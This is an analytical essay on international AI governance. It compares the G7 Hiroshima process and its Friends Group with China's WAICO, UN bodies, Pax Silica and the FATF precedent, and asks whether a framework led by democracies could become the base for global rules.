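China has so far offered mostly practical help. President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. Starr reported that China also plans centres for applying AI in Southeast Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Arab states, and wider access to Mazu, an AI weather-warning system. The conference in Shanghai produced two action plans, one on cooperation and development and one on ethical governance, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). It is unclear how far WAICO will carry out these plans.

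There is no sign yet that WAICO will set requirements for the most capable models. Because it is based in Shanghai, it could in principle bring in China's developers, which cannot report through the OECD. Few signatories other than China have much experience of building such models. Brazil, Malaysia and Russia, ranked between 24th and 29th, were the only other founders in the top 30 of the Global AI Index that Starr cited.

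### China's and the UN's case for including everyone

Xi presented WAICO as a way to "answer the call of the Global South" and told the conference that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" instead of one country's solo performance. China argues that AI will affect every country, so every country should share in its benefits and help govern it. On this view, cheap models and training are as much a part of governance as safety rules, because a country that can't use AI has little reason to care how others regulate it.

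Guterres made a similar argument at the same event, saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" and that every nation needed "a seat at the table", according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. He called WAICO a "natural development" of an AI governance initiative that Xi had proposed in 2023.

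*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by experts whom UN Secretary-General Guterres appointed, examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including a G7 ministerial statement on the Hiroshima process. All seven G7 countries were party to every initiative, while 118 countries were party to none. The Friends Group has since reduced the number of countries left out, but its members support texts that they didn't help to write, so much of the complaint about exclusion still applies.

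The UN can make this argument more convincingly than China can. Every UN member may attend the Global Dialogue, whereas WAICO had 37 signatories two weeks after it opened, about half the size of the Friends Group. No G7 country or EU member had signed, nor had India. An Asian diplomat quoted by TNW said China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries". China's offers of help are real, but WAICO is so far another group that only some countries have joined, and China leads it.

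WAICO also gives its members commercial opportunities. Starr reported that Dmitry Grigorenko, a Russian deputy prime minister, said Moscow hoped to use its membership to promote Russian AI abroad. Japan has a similar aim for its own AI industry.

### Governments that belong to both

Nine countries belong to both the Friends Group and WAICO, making up about a quarter of WAICO's signatories. Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos and Malaysia all sent ministers or officials of similar rank to the Friends Group meeting in Tokyo in March 2026, and became founding members of WAICO four months later. The other five are Kenya, Senegal and Serbia, along with Brunei and Viet Nam, which signed at the end of July. Of the nine Southeast Asian countries in the Friends Group, only the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand have not signed.

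The overlap may be larger, since the names of eight recent Friends Group members are unconfirmed and Kazakhstan could be among them. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Japan's Minister of Communications Welcomes Kazakhstan's Participation in the Hiroshima AI Process* reports talks on the country's participation in the group's activities but does not call it a member. Brazil was an observer in Tokyo and later became a founder in Shanghai.

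Indonesia has explained its decision most fully. Its coordinating minister for economic affairs, Airlangga Hartarto, said he signed on the president's instructions in order to promote economic development and the UN's development goals, ANTARA reported. Angga Raka Prabowo, a deputy minister, called WAICO part of "equitable technology transfer" and said membership would strengthen Indonesia's role in AI governance. In their reported remarks, neither minister presented this as a departure from the Hiroshima process, which Indonesia had joined the year before.

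Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, has described Malaysia's membership of the Friends Group similarly. He listed it among the partnerships that help the country develop its own policies and take part in making global ones, according to Twentytwo13's *Cooperation with other nations, international bodies allows Malaysia to be involved*. Cambodia's Ministry of Post and Telecommunications valued the Tokyo meeting as a chance to share experience and solutions. No confirmed statement from Malaysia, Cambodia or Laos explains why they also signed in Shanghai, but the same reasons would apply, since a government that wants training, investment and a say in global policy can get some of each from both groups.

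China is also willing to recruit from the Friends Group. Its new organisation invited Singapore, which leads several of the group's projects, to take part. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, told parliament that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations had no common position and that Singapore would consider the invitation alongside its wider relations. CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore's position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026) dates the reply to 9 September.

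The countries that Japan and China are trying to attract don't seem to have to leave one group to join the other, so membership is weak evidence of which side a government would support if the two groups produced conflicting rules. The leading AI powers are much more sharply divided. China is outside the Friends Group, and the United States and its main allies are outside WAICO.

### Pax Silica and the supply chain

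Pax Silica is an American initiative on the security of AI supply chains, especially semiconductors. It began in Washington in December 2025 and had 24 members by July 2026, including the European Union, India, Japan, Singapore and the United Kingdom. It concerns access to the chips, minerals and other inputs that AI needs. It doesn't set standards for how a developer tests or releases a model, so it isn't an alternative to the Hiroshima code.

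At least 20 of Pax Silica's 24 members are also in the Friends Group, a much closer match than WAICO's membership. Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. The same minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica agreement in Washington on 25 June and the WAICO agreement in Shanghai three weeks later, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026) and the Chinese foreign ministry. Airlangga told reporters that WAICO was "not necessarily at odds" with Pax Silica because the two had different priorities.

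That may become harder to maintain. In November, Japan, the United States, the United Kingdom and seven other countries signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology in AI supply chains, with China in mind, according to Jiji Press's *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026). A country can easily attend two sets of seminars on AI governance, but it may find it much harder to share technology with both sides if one restricts where its chips can go.

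### How the forums compare

| Forum | Who belongs | Main results | Does it bind anyone? | Does it deal with the most capable models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima process | The G7, which writes the texts; 70 Friends Group members, including the G7 | Principles, code of conduct, company reports | No | Yes, but without fixed thresholds |
| UN panel and dialogue | All 193 UN members; 40 experts on the panel | Scientific reports, annual meeting | No | The panel can study them |
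| AI summits | Governments and companies that the host invites | Declarations, company commitments, scientific report | No | Closely in 2023 and 2024, less since |
| Council of Europe convention | European and other states; signatories include the EU, Japan and the US | A treaty on AI and human rights | Yes, states that ratify it, once it is in force | Only under its general rules |
| Network of testing bodies | Ten founding members, all in the Friends Group | Joint tests, shared methods | No | Yes, through testing |
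| WAICO | 37 signatories by 31 July 2026 | Founding agreement | It has a treaty, but no known duties for developers | No known rules |

None of these forums has binding rules written for the most capable models. The company commitments from Seoul come closest in substance because they include a promise not to develop or deploy a model if its risks cannot be kept below set thresholds. The Council of Europe's convention is a treaty, so it is the nearest in legal form. The Hiroshima process is the only one with a standing system for publishing companies' answers about their own safety practices.

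The United States and China both take part in the UN's work and have both signed summit declarations, but none of the smaller groups includes both countries. The forums that do include both have no regular way to examine a model. The network can test models, but China was not among its founders, so it gives American and Chinese officials no routine way to check each other's claims about a dangerous system.

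## Whether a framework led by democracies could become the base for global rules

Supporters of the Hiroshima process hope that a text the G7 wrote in 2023 can grow into rules that most of the world accepts. Hiroki Habuka and David Socol de la Osa made the fullest case for this in their 2024 report for CSIS, just as the Friends Group was starting. They thought the process could be a "key foundation" for safety, and also for human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Others have added to the argument since, and it now runs roughly as follows:

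- Most leading developers answer to G7 governments. Habuka and Socol de la Osa wrote that "most global companies developing advanced AI systems" had their base in a G7 country.
- A small group can agree faster than the United Nations. The G7 ministers delivered their framework within about six months.
- The members accept the content because of what the CSIS report calls their "shared commitment to democratic principles", which larger forums lack.
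- Joining costs little. Callegari and Alaamer describe the process as a "flexible pathway" for countries that are still building AI institutions and are not ready to regulate.
- Governments can extend an existing text more easily than they can negotiate a new one. 春夏冬 made a similar point in October 2026, when the G7 chose to build on existing work.

Supporters differ in how much they expect. Habuka's later CSIS report, *Japan’s Agile AI Governance in Action* (2025), explores whether Japan could become a "trusted nexus" in a fragmented field, a more modest hope than a single foundation for global rules. The G7 has also described its own role narrowly, as coordination among like-minded countries, which need not produce global rules. According to 春夏冬, the French chair's statement of October 2026 stressed the group's "unique role" as a place for such coordination.

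### Where the leading developers are based

To check the claim about location, the table lists the 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, because they signed in the same month that CSIS published its report. Only one of them was Chinese, so the table also includes three other Chinese developers of leading models.

| Headquarters | Signed in Seoul, May 2024 | Others |
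|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| China | Zhipu AI | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI |

Eleven of the 16 signatories have their headquarters in G7 countries, so Habuka and Socol de la Osa were right about 2024. All the signatories except Zhipu AI come from countries in the Friends Group. Adding the three other Chinese companies lowers the G7's share to 11 of 19. The claim still holds for the developers with the strongest public models (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI), which are all American.

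The best Chinese models trail the leading American ones by only months, and Chinese companies publish the weights of many of them. Anyone can download such a model, remove its safeguards and run it in a G7 country without dealing with its developer. G7 governments can regulate businesses that use the model in their own countries, but they cannot make a company in Hangzhou or Beijing test it before release.

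"G7 law" is also imprecise about who has authority over these companies, because the G7 cannot legislate. Nine of the 11 G7 companies in the table are American, and none is from Japan, which has done the most to promote the code. If the US government declines to require something of its developers, the other members gain little from those developers being in a G7 country. The European Union has a different kind of power, because its AI Act applies to any general-purpose model on its market, including a Chinese one. That power comes from the size of the market, and the EU uses it to support its own code of practice.

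The CSIS report also cites the G7's share of world output, which it puts at about 26.4 per cent in 2023. The figure apparently adjusts for price differences between countries, since the seven produced more than 40 per cent at market exchange rates. On either measure, the G7 is too large for a global company to ignore, but its economic size alone is not enough to impose its rules on the rest of the world.

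### Speed and the value of an existing text

The G7 was faster than the UN. Its leaders ordered the process in May 2023 and endorsed the complete package in December. That same month, the UN's expert advisory body published only an interim report. The General Assembly did not settle the terms of its scientific panel and annual dialogue until August 2025, and the UN still has no code of conduct for AI developers.

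Yet the UN can be quick when the text is general. The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI by consensus in March 2024, less than four months after the G7 leaders endorsed their framework. The G7 has been slow whenever the next step was more demanding. Habuka and Socol de la Osa proposed that a second version of the code add a glossary, a way to classify systems by potential harm, standard formats for transparency and incident reports, certification, repeated audits, and a means of redress for people harmed by AI systems. More than two years later, the G7 has added none of these to the code, although the OECD has improved the format of the company reports.

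The group's interest in AI governance also changes with its presidency. *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) reports that governance of the leading models was "mostly absent from discussions" at the Canadian summit of June 2025. Shamir and Khullar saw this as part of a wider shift in how governments approached AI. With only eight participants, the group needs few signatures for an agreement, but there are few members to keep a subject on the agenda, and one reluctant government can stop the work.

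The existing text has practical advantages. Companies know the questionnaire, OECD staff run it, and governments that want a starting point can find one online. But these advantages evidently did not deter governments from agreeing on a new text. Serbia, already in the Friends Group, was among the 29 countries that signed the founding text of China's new organisation on the first day, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* (2026).

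### The OECD AI Principles as a precedent

The OECD AI Principles are the best evidence that a text by a limited group of countries can spread. In May 2019 the OECD's 36 members adopted them together with six other countries: Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. The document contains five principles about values, such as transparency, safety and accountability, and five recommendations to governments, such as investing in research and preparing workers for change.

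Less than three weeks later, ministers of the G20 countries met in Tsukuba, Japan, and attached the OECD's text to their own statement. China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, which belong to the G20 but had no part in writing the principles, thus supported a document under which those who develop and operate AI should respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values". Japan made this possible because it belonged to the OECD, held the G20 presidency that year, and had been promoting AI principles since 2016.

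However, the G20 treated the two non-binding halves differently. It "supports" the principles about values but only "takes note of" the recommendations to governments, which concern its members' own policies.

The OECD's definition of an AI system spread further than its principles did because lawmakers copied it, and it now helps determine which companies a regulator can fine. The US Congress used wording very close to the 2019 version in a 2020 law on AI research. The OECD revised the definition in November 2023, and the EU's AI Act, the Council of Europe's convention and California's law on frontier AI all follow the new version closely. The EU's legislators wrote in the act that they wanted to align the definition with the work of international organisations for legal certainty and wide acceptance.

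Supporters of the Hiroshima process are right to find this success encouraging. It also shows that text spreads when lawmakers need it. Every statute on AI has to define AI, so a ready-made definition saves lawmakers work and makes it easier for companies to comply in several countries. The G7's code contains nothing comparable. Habuka and Socol de la Osa noted in 2024 that there was no agreed way to identify an "advanced" system, whether by computing operations, the size and quality of the training data, or the kinds of input and output. They suggested that the code could settle the matter, but the G7 left the term undefined, and legislators in the EU and California wrote their own computing thresholds.

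Political conditions have also changed. The G20 agreed on a text about AI in 2019, but its digital ministers could not do so in September 2025. The United Kingdom will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to raise AI standards there. It could try to repeat what Japan did at Tsukuba, but it would be asking for much more. The OECD principles required almost nothing specific, while the code calls for companies to pay for outside testing, secure their model weights and publish what they find.

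### Why outsiders follow the rules on financial crime

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, resembles the Hiroshima process in several ways. G7 leaders created it at their 1989 summit in Paris. Its standards are recommendations that are not based on a treaty, and its secretariat works from the OECD's headquarters. The first 40 recommendations appeared within a year. More than 200 countries and territories have now committed to following them, though most had no part in drafting them.

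Outsiders complied because refusing made it harder to do business with banks in FATF member countries. FATF members examine one another through mutual evaluations, in which experts from several countries study a government's laws and visit to find out whether they work. Regional bodies do the same for countries outside the FATF. In June 2000 the FATF published a list of 15 countries and territories that it considered uncooperative, and asked its members' banks to take special care with customers there. In practice, a bank in New York or London runs more checks on such customers, takes longer to serve them and sometimes closes their accounts.

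The Philippines was on that first list. The FATF threatened countermeasures unless the country acted by the end of September 2001, and the president signed a law against money laundering one day before the deadline. Congress later had to strengthen the law, and the country left the list in 2005. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that being on the FATF's later "grey list" reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. The countries studied are varied, so the average should not be used to forecast the effect on any one of them, but it explains why finance ministers worry about the list.

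Some countries also joined the FATF after accepting standards they had not written, and then helped revise them. Russia was on the 2000 list, left it in 2002 and became a full member in 2003, though the FATF suspended it in 2023 over the war in Ukraine. China joined in 2007 and India in 2010.

| | FATF | Hiroshima process |
|---|---|---|
| Original authors | The G7, the European Commission and eight other countries | The G7, with the EU |
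| Who has to act | Governments, which then regulate banks | Companies |
| Outside checks | Evaluations by experts from other countries | OECD staff check that a report is complete |
| Cost of refusing | A place on a public list, and closer checks by foreign banks | None |
| Can outsiders gain a vote on the text? | Yes, by becoming members | No |
| Revisions of the main text | 1996, 2003 and 2012, with smaller changes since | None since 2023 |

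The comparison should allow for the FATF's greater age, since it did not publish a list of uncooperative countries until it was 11 years old. But it already had evaluations under way in its third year, and the Hiroshima process has nothing similar after three and a half years. The FATF model also has drawbacks. Small states have long complained that they bear the cost of rules made elsewhere, and cautious banks have cut off innocent charities and migrant workers. A government that wanted the same pressure behind an AI code would have to accept some harm of this kind.

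The G7's nearest equivalent to the FATF's pressure on outsiders would be access to the most capable models. iTnews reported that G7 leaders meeting at Evian in June 2026 discussed a plan to open advanced American models to "trusted partners" abroad. If a country had to apply the code at home to qualify, many governments would have a strong reason to do so, but no one is confirmed to have proposed this condition. Access also depends on the United States, whose administration dislikes international codes. Even with such a condition, the threat would be weaker than the FATF's, because a country that lost access to American models could download a Chinese one, whereas a bank that loses access to the dollar has few alternatives.

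OECD membership is a milder incentive. According to an extract published by the Government of Japan, Kishida also used the speech announcing the Friends Group to welcome the OECD's plans for admitting Argentina and Indonesia, and Thailand's application to join. All three countries belong to the Friends Group. The OECD reviews candidates against its own legal instruments, including the AI Principles. The code of conduct is a G7 document outside that review, so a candidate can ignore it without harming its application.

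### What "democratic" means in this case

Supporters of the process often call it democratic, which can mean that democracies wrote the rules, that the governments supporting the rules are democracies, or that the rules protect democratic values. The evidence for each of these claims is quite different.

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) classifies almost every country by its type of government at the end of 2025. Its data come from V-Dem, a project at the University of Gothenburg that relies on ratings by more than 4,200 scholars and other experts. According to the summary by Our World in Data (2026), electoral democracies hold meaningful, free and fair multiparty elections. In liberal democracies, citizens also have further individual and minority rights, and courts and the legislature constrain the government. Electoral autocracies hold elections that fall short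 of that standard, and in closed autocracies voters cannot choose the government through multiparty elections.

The G7 countries that wrote the rules were all democracies in 2023 and still were at the end of 2025. But V-Dem now classes the United States as an electoral democracy, after more than 50 years as a liberal one. Nord and colleagues also name Italy and the United Kingdom among ten countries where a significant decline in democracy became visible in 2025. The "shared commitment" that CSIS relied on in 2024 is less secure than it was, at least by this measure.

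It is also doubtful that the commitment made agreement possible. China, Russia and Saudi Arabia accepted very similar general language in the G20, and China co-sponsored the UN resolution of March 2024. Shared values probably matter more for detailed rules, which the G7 has not yet written, because those require governments to trust one another with information about dangerous models.

**A quarter of the supporting governments are not democracies.** The table covers the 61 countries confirmed as members of the Friends Group in February 2026. It leaves out the eight that joined later, which could change the totals.

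| Type of government, end of 2025 | Friends Group countries | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies | 26 EU countries (all except Hungary); Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Iceland, Israel, Japan, Malaysia, New Zealand, Norway, Peru, Senegal, South Korea, Switzerland, United Kingdom, United States | 44 |
| Democracies close to the dividing line | Kenya, Nigeria | 2 |
| Autocracies close to the dividing line | Indonesia, Mexico | 2 |
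| Electoral autocracies | Cambodia, Egypt, Hungary, India, Philippines, Serbia, Singapore, Thailand, Türkiye | 9 |
| Closed autocracies | Laos, United Arab Emirates, Viet Nam | 3 |
| Not covered by V-Dem | Brunei, an absolute monarchy | 1 |

Malaysia is the least certain entry. Nord and colleagues' population shares for East Asia and the Pacific add up only if Malaysia counts as a democracy. Singapore and Senegal are in the table under V-Dem's long-standing ratings. Some other placings are also open to dispute, because the method sorts countries into distinct categories when the differences between them are gradual. Freedom House's *Countries and Territories* uses a 100-point scale and a middle category, "Partly Free", which suits countries such as Indonesia better than either of V-Dem's main labels.

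Counting Brunei, 46 of the 61 countries are democracies and 15 are not. Only three of the 38 OECD countries (Hungary, Mexico and Türkiye) are autocracies by this measure, compared with 12 of the other 23 members. The group may be becoming less democratic as it grows. Eleven countries joined between the two Tokyo meetings, and of the seven whose names are confirmed, three (Egypt, Indonesia and the Philippines) are classed as autocracies.

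Nord and colleagues argue that counting countries can mislead because it gives a small island the same weight as India. About 2.4 billion of the roughly 4 billion people in these 61 countries live under governments that V-Dem classes as autocracies. India accounts for well over half of those 2.4 billion people, so the result depends heavily on India's rating.

Japan could hardly have built a large group from democracies alone. The world had 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, and nearly three-quarters of its people lived in autocracies. For many of the code's purposes, including autocracies does no harm, since a one-party state has as much reason as a democracy to keep a model from helping someone make a chemical weapon. In keeping with this, Japan promotes "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" to new members and seldom says much about how they choose their governments. In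 the same 2024 speech, Kishida said that the OECD should be a companion to other countries "rather than imposing values".

The code offers little protection for democratic values. In its introduction, the G7 tells organisations not to develop or deploy AI in ways that undermine those values. The code also lists threats to democratic values and human rights among the risks developers should consider. Labels on AI-generated content could help voters recognise a forged video. Under the code, these labels need not identify the user, which matters to anyone who criticises a government anonymously.

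But nearly all of this concerns companies, and the most common threats to democracy come from governments. Nord and colleagues found that 32 of the 44 countries where democracy was declining had increased media censorship. A government that used AI to find and silence its critics could remain in the Friends Group without breaking any promise it made there.

Habuka and Socol de la Osa noticed this gap in 2024, although they viewed the process favourably overall. They suggested limits on how governments use AI, including requirements for a legal basis, legitimate aims, oversight and redress, and safeguards to ensure that AI "does not minimize dissent". The subtitle of their 2025 journal article, *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, refers to a common framework for human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But limits on governments would make membership harder to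 accept for many of the newer members, so the G7 would find it very hard to strengthen the democratic content of the code and recruit widely at the same time.

### China, poorer countries and the price of a large membership

China's absence is the most serious objection to calling the process a base for global rules. A safety standard works badly if it leaves out the second-largest group of leading developers, and American companies will resist stricter duties that their Chinese rivals can avoid. Defenders can reply that the rules should start where the strongest models are, and that China has accepted rules drafted by others before. Their best example is the Financial Action Task Force, which China joined 18 years after the G7 created it.

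The reply works for general principles, which China has already accepted twice, but it is much weaker for the code. China had a strong reason to join the FATF, because its banks needed to do business with the rest of the world, and joining gave it a part in later decisions. By contrast, Chinese AI developers can do without a G7 endorsement in most of their markets. They cannot file reports with the OECD, and their government could at most enter a group that supports a text other countries control. AI capabilities also change every few months, so if China took 18 years to join, as it did with the FATF, it would be too late for the code to serve its purpose.

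Poorer countries have a different complaint. Even Callegari and Alaamer, who favour the process, warn that many developing nations risk "being shaped by external standards rather than defining their own". They write that smaller economies could end up with systems that only partly reflect their languages and priorities. The order of events supports this worry. On 30 October 2023, G7 leaders released the principles for developers and the code, and on the same day told their ministers to consult governments beyond the group, "including developing and emerging economies". The ministers finished the rest of the package 32 days later, and the code did not change.

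Japan responds that members help shape how the process works in practice, which is partly true. Thailand and its neighbours can comment on the OECD's policy toolkit, Singapore is comparing the code with Southeast Asian guidance, and G7 ministers welcomed more members from developing countries in May 2026, but none of these activities lets a government change the code.

The unfairness is smaller than in the FATF's case, however. The FATF's rules obliged poor countries to pass laws, train officials and supervise banks. The code places few demands on governments, and its duties fall mainly on rich companies in rich countries. A ministry in Dakar pays nothing when Google tests a model more thoroughly, and Senegalese citizens may be a little safer. But Senegal loses the chance to influence what Google tests. Its government might care most about how well a model works in Wolof, or whether a clinic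 can rely on the model's advice, and the G7's list of risks mentions neither. Poorer countries are therefore more at risk of being overlooked than overburdened.

Other critics think the process fails because nobody can enforce it. Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy wrote in June 2025 that "voluntary commitments will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights." Communist members of Japan's parliament went much further than asking for enforceable law. They asked their government to call on other countries to pause or ban the development of the most advanced AI, but 春夏冬 noted that the G7's discussions were far from that position.

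The Hiroshima code of conduct could become a base for global rules even though it carries no penalties, provided that legislators find something in it precise enough to use. The OECD has no power to punish anyone over its definition of AI, but the EU enforces laws that rely on that definition. So far legislators have found little in the code that is precise enough, and the countries with binding laws on frontier AI have mostly written the detailed duties themselves.

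The remaining criticism is that the process has attracted broad support by requiring very little. The Government of Japan acknowledges part of this, saying that the drafters chose abstract wording to win agreement. The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group also requires little of its members. Its joint plan is voluntary, and Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications counted only about half of them at the meeting that produced it.

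Supporters can fairly answer that many successful agreements began with an easy first step, and that governments that already meet regularly will find a harder step less daunting. The FATF's recommendations were much looser in 1990 than they are today, but it tightened them repeatedly and checked at each stage whether countries had done what they promised. The Friends Group has grown from 49 members to 70, but the code they support has not changed since the group started.
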